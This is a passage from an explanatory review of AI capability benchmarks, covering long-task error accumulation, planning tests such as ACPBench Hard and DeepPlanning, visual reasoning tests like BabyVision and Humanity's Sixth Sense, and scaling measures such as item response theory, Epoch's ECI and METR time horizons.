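Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained mistakes. This probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, which makes new mistakes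 more likely after a history full of them.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that did not reason, deleting the old turns also helped. *LEAD* (2026) uses an extreme version of this as a baseline for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, in which the model sees only the current position and makes one move. However, a model with no record of its moves is less likely to notice that the position is already wrong.

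The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's to 99.95%. A difference of 0.04 percentage points therefore makes one model's limit about five times the other's.

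This task is easier than most plans in one respect, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, while the moves of a puzzle depend on each other. The results show that models can fail at long tasks through execution errors alone, but not that such errors caused every failure in Apple's puzzles. Failures on the three-pair river crossing look more like failures to apply the rules.

Plan length alone is no longer the obstacle it was for models in early 2025. On the competition tasks used by Corrêa and colleagues, later models wrote several valid plans of more than 500 steps without tools, twice the length of the eight-disk solution.

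### Questions about the parts of planning

When a model produces a bad plan, the score does not show which part of planning went wrong. ACPBench Hard therefore tests each part separately. Kokel and colleagues wrote 1,040 open-ended questions, ten for each of eight question types in each of 13 planning domains. In one question, the model is given a description of trucks, an airplane and packages in two cities, and must identify which facts become true and which become false when a certain package is loaded into a certain truck. Programs check all the answers, sometimes by running a planner.

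The 15 models in their study date from 2024 and 2025. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, later gave the same questions to newer open models. The last column shows their strongest published case study, with reasoning switched on:

| Question | Best of the 15 models | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| What does this action change? | 89% | 76% |
| Which action brings the goal closer? | 80% | – |
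| Which step of this plan is the first illegal one? | 78% | 93% |
| Which fact can never become true? | 68% | 57% |
| Which steps could this plan do without? | 65% | – |
| Which fact must every plan make true on the way? | 56% | 54% |
| Which actions are legal now? | 44% | 39% |
| Which action can never become legal? | 13% | 7% |

The test conditions probably lowered some of the original scores. Kokel and colleagues limited most models to 1,000 tokens per answer, far fewer than reasoning models often write even on small puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 scored below DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, on six of the eight question types. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI with a limit of 4,000 tokens, chose a good next action 78% of the time but scored zero on listing the legal actions. A model that could not recognise legal actions would rarely choose a good one, so it probably scored zero because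 of the length or form of its answers.

The question about legal actions is also scored strictly, so a list with one missing or extra action gets no credit. With partial credit, the best model's score would rise from 44% to 57%.

Qwen3.5-27B did badly on several question types even though it could use up to 32,768 tokens, so token limits do not fully explain the failures. Huang and colleagues analysed which questions the same models tended to get right and found two separate abilities. The ability to follow the immediate effects of actions improved with larger models and longer reasoning, but the ability to work out what can or cannot happen at any point in the future hardly improved with either.

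They tested this by giving Qwen3.5-27B some of the missing information. On questions about facts that can never become true, the model scored 55% without help and 70% with a complete list of the facts that can become true. A partial list lowered its score to 37%, presumably because it treated facts missing from the list as impossible. When it had to write a program to generate the list, it scored 35%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly.

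The lowest scores remain puzzling. When asked to name an action that could never become legal, Qwen3.5-27B was right only 10% of the time, even with a list of every action that could. It should only have had to name an action missing from the list, so something besides the search must be lowering the score, perhaps the way the question is posed. Huang and colleagues also found that some of the benchmark's labels for facts that every plan must make true are inexact.

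A solver can succeed by finding one working plan, without being able to show that something can never happen, which requires ruling out every route. A model must do the same to recognise an impossible task, which o1-preview and several later systems did poorly. Huang and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, so it is unclear how far the weakness extends to them.

### Trips and shopping baskets

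Planning puzzles supply all the facts, but a person planning a holiday has to look up trains, prices and opening hours. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba built *DeepPlanning*, a benchmark of tasks that require this kind of searching, and released it in January. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. In each travel task, the model uses nine tools to search a database that averages about 7,700 records.

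One sample answer is a two-day itinerary for three people travelling from Hefei to Nanjing. It accounts for every minute from a 6:19 train to the journey home, including taxi rides and a wait for a museum to open, and gives a total cost of 2,923 yuan. In the shopping tasks, the model must fill a basket within a budget, and a coupon can make a more expensive item the cheaper choice overall.

The researchers built each task backwards from a solution and adjusted the database until exactly one best answer remained. They also hid some constraints in the data, such as a flight with only two seats left when four people are travelling. A program checks each travel plan on eight practical points, including timing, opening hours and costs, and on the traveller's wishes. The plan counts as correct only if it passes every check. A shopping basket must match the reference basket exactly.

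GPT-5.2 led the first results with 44.6%, the average of 35.0% on travel and 54.2% on shopping. Its travel plans passed an average of 88.5% of the eight practical checks, and 83.3% of them met all of the traveller's wishes. If these results were independent, 31% of its plans (0.885^8 × 0.833) would pass everything, close to the actual 35%. Adding constraints therefore lowers the success rate in much the same way as adding steps.

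Errors are not always independent, though. On the official leaderboard for Qwen's *DeepPlanning*, Claude Opus 4.6 passed slightly fewer of the checks than GPT-5.2 but got 61.5% of its travel plans completely right, compared with the 24% the formula would give. Its errors must have been concentrated in fewer plans, which is much better for a traveller than one mistake in almost every plan.

That leaderboard dates from 3 March 2026, when Qwen, Alibaba's model team, also changed several shopping tasks and corrected wrong reference answers. GPT-5.2's shopping score then rose from 54.2% to 61.4%, while GPT-5's fell from 44.2% to 42.1%. Travel scores for models already listed did not change, so the rise in the best travel score from 35.0% to 61.5% in two months came from a better model. The leaderboard has no results for models released since mid-2026, and 61.5% is probably well below what the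 current leaders would score.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the errors in 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common errors (153) affected the plan as a whole, such as overlapping activities or a missed combination of coupons. Another 107 involved constraints the user had not mentioned. Scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven. They report no human score, and a person searching thousands of records for the single best answer would make mistakes too.

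### What still goes wrong

*BABA-Bench* (2026), a more recent test of long tasks, evaluated 14 frontier models in October on 47 simulated cases in which an agent acts on behalf of a patient. The agent has at most 150 actions to find facts, contact the right people and reach outcomes that the prompt does not spell out. After every action, the software gives it an updated file of what it has found, so the test depends less on memory. The best model was not significantly better than the next five, so the results are of little use for comparing the leading models.

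Plan length is now the smallest difficulty, at least when the rules are explicit and the model can reason before it answers. The best evidence of remaining weakness comes from tasks where a model must rule out every possibility, or must find many connected constraints itself and then satisfy them. The weakness in ruling out possibilities is well documented only for open models and older commercial ones. The weakness with connected constraints was still clear in the leading models of March 2026, but it was shrinking quickly.

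## Which visual patterns do models still miss, and why?

A planning task in PDDL gives a model every fact as exact text. With a photograph or drawing, the model first has to find the facts in the image, and it may get them wrong before it starts reasoning.

### How an image becomes tokens

A multimodal model usually combines a language model with a second network, called a vision encoder, that processes pictures. The software cuts the picture into small square patches, and the encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that describes what the patch contains. The language model then processes these vectors as image tokens, along with the tokens of the written question.

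An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Many systems merge neighbouring patches to save computing power. If a system merges them in groups of four, the language model receives 1,024 image tokens.

Models can lose fine detail in several ways. The software may shrink a large picture before dividing it into patches, which can erase a thin line. A line that crosses many patches reaches the language model in pieces, and the model must work out which pieces belong together. The encoder also learns to keep the information its training rewards, so if it is trained largely to match pictures to captions, it will preserve the presence of a red car more reliably than the exact curve of its bumper.

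The encoder can be a tiny part of the whole system. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 401 million for the encoder, or about one in 7,000. This ratio alone does not show that the encoder is too small, because the rest of the network also processes the image tokens.

The language model can refer back to the image vectors while it reasons, so it does not depend entirely on an initial description. But it writes its intermediate steps in words, which are a poor way to record the exact shape of a curve.

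### BabyVision by type of question

BabyVision's questions fall into four categories: spotting small differences, tracking lines and paths, understanding three-dimensional structure, and recognising patterns such as rotation and mirroring. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in January 2026 with 49.7% overall, trailed adults by 41 to 51 percentage points in every category. Chen and colleagues report that most of the leading models scored below the average three-year-old on the 20 questions that children also answered. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below typical six-year-olds.

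Results varied much more between the 22 narrower question types, some of which appear here under the names that Chen and colleagues use:

| Question type | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines Observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Logic Patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| 3D Views | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Rotation Patterns | 100% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| 2D Pattern Completion | 100% | 52.5% | 32.5% |
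| Mirroring Patterns | 88.9% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count 3D Blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find the Same | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Connect the Lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro did well on one test of following lines and very badly on another. The percentages fit a total of only 9 questions for Lines Observation and 19 for Connect the Lines, so single rows of the table are weak evidence. The evidence is stronger for the broader pattern that models did best when a rule involved separate, easily named elements, and worst when they had to compare exact shapes or count blocks hidden behind others.

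Chen and colleagues describe four ways in which models fail, with one example of each from Gemini 3 Pro:

- **Losing fine detail.** The model had to find the piece that fills a gap in a hexagonal figure. It described the options in terms of "shoulders" and "protrusions" and chose one with the wrong outline.
- **Losing track of a line.** In the rubbish-sorting puzzle, the model switched lines at a crossing.
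- **Failing to picture a solid object.** The model had to choose the side view of a block structure. It reduced the structure to a list of column heights and chose a view that did not match.
- **Finding the wrong pattern.** In a series of coloured octagons, the model followed the position of two brown segments and missed how the figure as a whole was changing.

Chen and colleagues attribute all four failures to what they call the verbalization bottleneck. They argue that models translate a picture into something like language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever language cannot express. The examples fit this explanation but do not prove it. Chen and colleagues do not count how often each failure occurs, and they rely on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

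### Answering by drawing

People often solve a maze by drawing the route, and few would describe every turn in words. Chen and colleagues therefore turned 280 of the questions into BabyVision-Gen, a test for models that generate images. The model receives the original picture and must mark the answer on it, for example by circling the odd one out or drawing a path.

These models' low scores suggest that words are not the only obstacle. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest at 18.3%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 at 9.8% and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit at 4.8%. All three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines.

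The scores are not directly comparable with those on the original test. A model may find the right route through a maze but fail to draw it precisely, and the grader accepts only solutions that follow the same route as the reference drawing. The grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with people on 269 of 280 drawings by Nano Banana Pro. But people accepted 26.8% of those drawings, well above the model's published average. The grader accepted 25%, which does not fit the small spread between runs that Chen and colleagues report, so these drawings must come from a different run. The best model's true score may therefore be somewhat higher than 18.3%, but letting models draw their answers clearly did not solve the problem.

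### Two more tests at primary-school level

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ten types of visual task, with 50 multiple-choice questions per type. GPT-5 did best with 67.3%, while three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3%. GPT-5 scored 82% on visual memory but only 48% on tracking. Models also tended to report what is typical instead of what the image showed, such as four legs on a cat that had five.

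Wang and colleagues suggest that cutting images into patches breaks up continuous lines, which would explain the low tracking scores, but they did not test this by changing the patches. They also found that larger models did not always score higher. Qwen3-VL scored 38.6% with 8 billion parameters and 36.3% with 30 billion, though a difference that small could easily be chance on about 500 questions.

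*Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) uses 701 multiple-choice questions from end-of-primary-school exams in Zambia and India. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78%, the highest of 45 models. Folding lowered accuracy most, by about nine points, followed by reflection and rotation. The questions retain the defects of the photocopied exam papers, and average accuracy across all models fell from 38% on clean questions to about 30% on those with the most visible defects.

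They set the minimum for classroom use at 94%, the share of questions on which three adults independently gave the same answer. That figure does not measure how well pupils do. The models in both studies date from January 2026 or earlier. Gemini 4 Neon scored 94.0% in November, but on an unrelated test with the same name, Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*.

### BabyVision six months later

The best published BabyVision score rose by 41 points in the six months to July 2026, to within four points of the adult average of 94.1%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3. All three models could write and run Python code while they worked. Some of BabyVision's authors work at Moonshot AI, but the company reported higher scores for two competitors' models than for its own.

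The January models worked without Python, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. With code, a model can enlarge part of a picture, count the pixels of one colour or trace a line step by step. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, Python doubled Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%. A question counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On MathVision, a set of maths problems with diagrams, Python added less than four percentage points to a score already at 94.8%.

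Better tools and better models probably both contributed to the rise on BabyVision. Contamination may have too, because the questions have been public since January, but the 41-point gain is far larger than the measured effects of contamination on capable models.

### What a picture implies

BabyVision tests whether a model can see what a picture shows, while *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it can infer what a picture or video does not show directly. In one task, the solver must judge whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. In another, the solver must say why a person in a video stops chasing a bus. In a third, the solver must work out a hidden label on a beaker from the regular steps between the labels next to it.

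The benchmark has 288 images and 234 videos. It covers time and cause, physical space, social understanding, and abstract patterns or consequences. These are the results for some of the 25 models in the October 2026 study, mostly at their highest reasoning effort:

| Solver | All tasks | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
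| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 51.3% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 47.2% | 34.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8% | 44.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, blind | 6.6% | 2.4% | 11.7% |

Gemini 4 Argon later scored 55.4% on Scale Labs' leaderboard, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. This put it level with GPT-6 Astra in late October, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

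Social understanding was the weakest area for most models. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1% there, compared with 58.2% on time and cause. People also found the social tasks harder, but still scored 89.1%.

The blind control shows that models need the pictures and videos, although 6.6% may understate what a model could score by guessing. Guo and colleagues told the model not to guess if it lacked information. A model that guessed on every yes-or-no or left-or-right question would probably have scored higher. Even so, GPT-6 Astra answered only four of the 522 tasks correctly on all three blind attempts.

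### How Guo and colleagues chose and graded the tasks

Human annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and three rounds of independent review reduced them to 522. The first round removed about two thirds. Reviewers rejected a task if it required specialist knowledge, if zooming in on the right spot would make the answer obvious, or if they could not agree on the answer.

Guo and colleagues do not describe removing questions that models could answer, so the low model scores are unlikely to come from the kind of selection used for Humanity's Last Exam. As with BabyVision, however, the requirement for agreement probably raised the human score, which came from twenty annotators. They felt unsure about 63 of the tasks but still got 85.7% of those right.

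Models answer in their own words. Each task has one or more required points, and an answer that misses any of them counts as wrong. Claude Opus 5 grades the answers without seeing the picture, using the question, the required points and a human reference answer. Guo and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google regrade the answers of five models. All three graders ranked the models in the same order, and each pair of graders agreed on more than 95% of answers.

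This agreement shows that the grading is consistent, but all three graders treated the reference answer as correct, and some reference answers are open to dispute. In one task, the solver must say whether two more books would fit in front of a particular book on a shelf. GPT-6 Astra said no because that book was almost touching a separator. The reference answer is yes, because someone could push the other books along. In another task, the solver must say what caused a pile of debris, and the reference answer is that the image does not show the cause. Astra's guess of an earthquake was overconfident, but the question encourages guessing.

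Most of the published failures are clearer. GPT-6 Astra described the chains between a team of horses and a plough as slack when they were straight and taut. GPT-6 Sol was shown a robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air. When asked what the robot needed before it could move by itself, the model suggested power and a program, without mentioning that it had to be turned over.

People gave the reference answer 93.1% of the time, so a few disputed reference answers could not explain a gap of almost 40 points. Questions about feelings and intentions need more caution. Guo and colleagues warn that agreement within a narrow group of annotators does not make an inference universal, and they treat these results as a measure of agreement with the annotators.

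### What tools and more reasoning add

Guo and colleagues also ran four models on 388 of the tasks inside coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The models could crop and enlarge images, extract frames from videos and run other programs:

| Model | Coding tool | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% |
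| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% |

The Claude models gained more from tools, but they also wrote more than 42,000 tokens of reasoning per task, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra might gain more if it used tools as heavily, but each model ran in only one coding tool, so the results cannot separate the model's effect from the software's.

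Tools helped Claude Opus 5 identify the winning team in a rugby video. Without them, it chose the wrong team on all three attempts, partly because it mistook a kneeling player's posture for a sign of defeat. When it had tools, it sampled more frames from the seconds after the final whistle, enlarged a group of players and found the team in white celebrating.

Tools can also make a wrong answer look better supported. In another task, the solver had to say where a hanging light bulb would land if it fell. Without tools, Opus 5 correctly answered that the bulb would fall behind a man's head. With tools, it measured the bulb's horizontal position to a fraction of a pixel, drew a vertical line down the image and concluded that the bulb would land on his head. It noted that the bulb might hang further back, but dismissed the possibility.

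This mistake was typical. Across the four models, tools reduced total failures from 944 to 759, and failures from misjudging size or fit fell by 23%. But enlarging a flat image gives no new view of the scene, and failures from treating objects that overlap in the picture as if they were at the same depth fell only from 102 to 101.

For the Claude models, raising reasoning effort helped less than tools did. Going from the lowest to the highest effort setting raised overall scores by about 11 points for GPT-6 Astra, about six for Claude Opus 5.5 and about three for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On one group of tasks that required working out what had happened earlier, Astra's score fell by 14 points when effort rose from high to extra high. Guo and colleagues take results like this as a sign that careful deliberation is not what matters most. But the drop was seven of 50 tasks on a single attempt, so it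 could be chance.

Scores on videos also depend on how many frames the model receives. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models received each video as up to 500 still frames, shrunk to at most 768 pixels on the longer side. GPT-6 Astra's score on the videos rose from 33.8% with 10 frames to 51.7% with 500. In the longest clip, which lasts 28 minutes, 500 frames are more than three seconds apart, so a quick gesture can fall between them. But missing frames cannot be the main problem, because Astra scored only 55.6% on still images, which it received at up to 4,096 pixels.

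### Are the failures in seeing or in reasoning?

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by their main cause. They attributed 53% to errors in perception, such as misreading which way someone is facing, and 41% to errors in inferring what the picture does not show, such as a person's intention. They attributed only 5% to faulty logic.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Claude Opus 5 assigned every label from the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, without seeing the picture or the model's reasoning. Guo and colleagues report no human check of the labels. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged only 40 tokens. If an answer that short says a fish will hit a rock when it will hit the sand, the label has to be a guess about whether the model misread the fish's direction or misjudged its path.

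The labels may also depend more on the question than on how each model failed. When several models failed the same task, typically about 80% of them received the same label. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that models share weaknesses. But the labelling model was given the same question and reference answer each time, so it would tend to repeat a label even if the models had failed for different reasons.

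The results also depend on where the line between perception and inference is drawn. The most common single cause, at 21%, is missing the decisive cue, which Guo and colleagues count as a failure of inference. But failing to notice a dropped handkerchief, for example, could just as well be a failure of perception. Reclassifying this cause would raise perception's share from 53% to about 75%. On the other hand, the perception category includes mistaking a person's role, and identifying a role usually requires inference.

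The low share for logic is more believable, but it is partly due to the choice of tasks. Guo and colleagues excluded questions that require calculation or expertise, so models had few long chains of logic in which to make errors.

Experiments that change what a model can see are better evidence of why it fails than error labels are. Closer inspection with tools corrected many errors, so some failures must come from misperceiving the image. In the light bulb example, by contrast, the model located the object precisely but drew the wrong conclusion about depth. Both kinds of failure occur, but the available evidence does not support exact percentages for each.

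### Puzzles that can be written as numbers

Models' success on ARC puzzles doesn't contradict these results, because it usually doesn't depend on visual perception. People see the puzzles, but models usually receive the grids as numbers, which contain everything that matters in the puzzle. The models' accuracy fell sharply when Beger and colleagues gave them images instead.

The screens in ARC-AGI-3's games can also be written exactly as numbers. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on those games show that it can work out unfamiliar rules from exact information, but they are weak evidence of how well it can interpret a street scene.

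Many BabyVision questions lie between these two extremes. A program can often extract the necessary data from the picture, such as the path of a coloured line, even though the picture is not supplied as a list of numbers. This may be why models with Python did so well. No simple program can extract a person's intention from a photograph, or measure how far a bulb hangs behind someone's head.

Four models have scores on both tests:

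| Model | BabyVision, with Python | Humanity's Sixth Sense, without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 23.5% |

The models rank in the same order on BabyVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense, which suggests that the tests measure some of the same abilities. But a model can score close to adults on BabyVision and still fail about two thirds of the tasks on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Tool use explains only part of this difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 35.8% on the second test even with tools.

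Reading professional charts also depends on exact visual information. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists results for Chartography, a test with specialised graphics such as survival curves and contour maps. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 71%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45%. Some errors may come from interpreting the charts rather than seeing them, since the test also requires knowledge of the field.

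### A lasting limit or a temporary lag?

Chen and colleagues think that progress will probably require new designs that preserve visual information while a model reasons. One of their experiments gives this view some support. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 1,400 similar questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score on pattern completion almost doubled, from 23.3% to 45.0%, but its score on the tracking questions fell slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues explain that this type of training encourages longer written reasoning, which helps least when the task is hard to put into words.

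The experiment used one small model and little data, so it does not show that more training would also fail. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) attributes weak spatial ability partly to scarce and unbalanced training data, a problem developers can correct without changing how models represent images. Developers have also begun to train on images and text together on a large scale. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion mixed image and text tokens (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). The model scored 60% on the primary-school exam questions, while the next-best open models reached about 45%, though its large size may explain part of the lead.

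Later BabyVision scores show that models have narrowed the gap on tracking questions. The percentages in the January tables imply that the benchmark has 83 of these questions. Even if all of Claude Fable 5's errors on the benchmark had been on tracking questions, it would have answered more than half of them correctly, compared with 43% for Gemini 3 Pro. But a model can avoid the supposed bottleneck by tracing lines with a program, so this improvement does not show that the bottleneck has gone.

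Scores without tools are a fairer test of that. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 24 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points more than Claude Opus 5. Gains this large are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit that all current models share. But companies do not publish these models' designs, so the gains could come from better training or from the kind of new design that Chen and colleagues called for.

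Some weaknesses are also specific to particular models. On 27 tasks about whether a person or object could reach something, GPT-6 Astra scored 22% at its highest effort setting, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Describing images in words probably doesn't make these tasks impossible, since Claude succeeded on many of them.

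The evidence therefore suggests that these weaknesses are temporary rather than permanent, most clearly for patterns that a program can measure. The evidence is weaker for depth and social situations, where tools help less or the best models remain far behind people. Running the newest models on BabyVision's tracking questions without Python would be a useful next test, because a high score would show that they can follow a line from the image alone.

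## How can progress be tracked when each benchmark is soon saturated?

BabyVision may soon join the benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models. Researchers can replace it with a harder one, but scores on the new test will start low again. The percentages alone do not show whether 40% on the new test is better than 90% on the old one. To follow progress over several years, researchers need a scale that covers both tests.

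### Ability minus difficulty

Psychologists had a similar problem with people who take different exams. They developed item response theory, which separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions, and *AI Measurement Science* makes the case for using it on AI. The theory treats the chance *p* of a correct answer as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

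Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is the slope, which determines how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

With a slope of 1, the formula gives these average scores on two tests, one easy and one hard:

| Ability | Test of difficulty 0 | Test of difficulty 4 |
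|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

The same improvement in ability adds 3 percentage points on the easy test and 23 on the hard one. Progress therefore seems to slow as scores approach the ceiling, even if ability is rising as fast as before.

Small gains are also harder to distinguish from chance. With a slope of 1, the information each question provides about ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and 0.018 when it is 98%, so one question of the right difficulty provides as much information as about 14 easy ones. The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For a model of ability 4, 100 questions give a standard error of 0.75 on the easy test and 0.2 on the hard one. Questions that are far too hard are as uninformative as easy ones, because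 *p*(1 − *p*) is the same at 2% as at 98%.

### Linking tests through the models that took them

Item response theory can also compare models that have no test in common. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model A scores 73% on an old test and 27% on a newer one. Its ability is then one unit above the old test's difficulty and one unit below the newer test's, so the newer test is two units harder. Model B scores 73% on the newer test and 27% on the newest, so B is two units above A, and the newest test is one unit above B. Model C takes only the newest test and scores 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, which is three units above A's ability.

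*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this idea to whole benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses this approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, with some scores coming from Epoch AI's own tests and others from public leaderboards and company reports. Companies may publish only flattering results, but Epoch AI reduces this bias by reporting its own tests whatever the outcome.

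Real scores never fit together as neatly as in the example, so Epoch AI estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses Bayesian statistics to find a range of plausible values for each. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for switching to a Bayesian model.

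The zero point and the units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so it separates similar models better but saturates sooner. A model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best models would cover that range in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

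### What the index shows

Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without such reasoning. These are some of the models that set records:

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | fixed by definition |
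| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-6 Astra then reached 166, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. At 14 points a year from GPT-5, the top score would have been about 168 by then, so the record is roughly five months ahead of that trend. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra is inexact, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new data arrive, which can shift earlier scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) names those two models as the current leaders.

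The index does not always separate the best models. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which came out between April and July 2026, all scored between 161 and 162.5, with intervals about six points wide. The intervals in the table also widen towards the top, partly because they show uncertainty relative to the two fixed models, and the newest models are furthest from those two. A shortage of hard benchmarks probably contributes too.

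### Measuring tasks in human working time

An ECI of 174 means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

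METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure used until November 2026. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates. Each model makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

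*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

In this formula, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task and *H* is the model's time horizon. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. For a hypothetical model with a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.7, the formula gives a success rate of 94% on one-hour tasks, 80% on four-hour tasks, 50% on 16-hour tasks and 20% on 64-hour tasks.

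The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, and models usually finish much faster than people. A model also doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

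| Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | about one work week | Faisal |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026). Cotra wrote that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The latest figure comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which would mean about tenfold growth in a year, compared with less than fourfold at the earlier rate.

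### How good is human time as a measure of difficulty?

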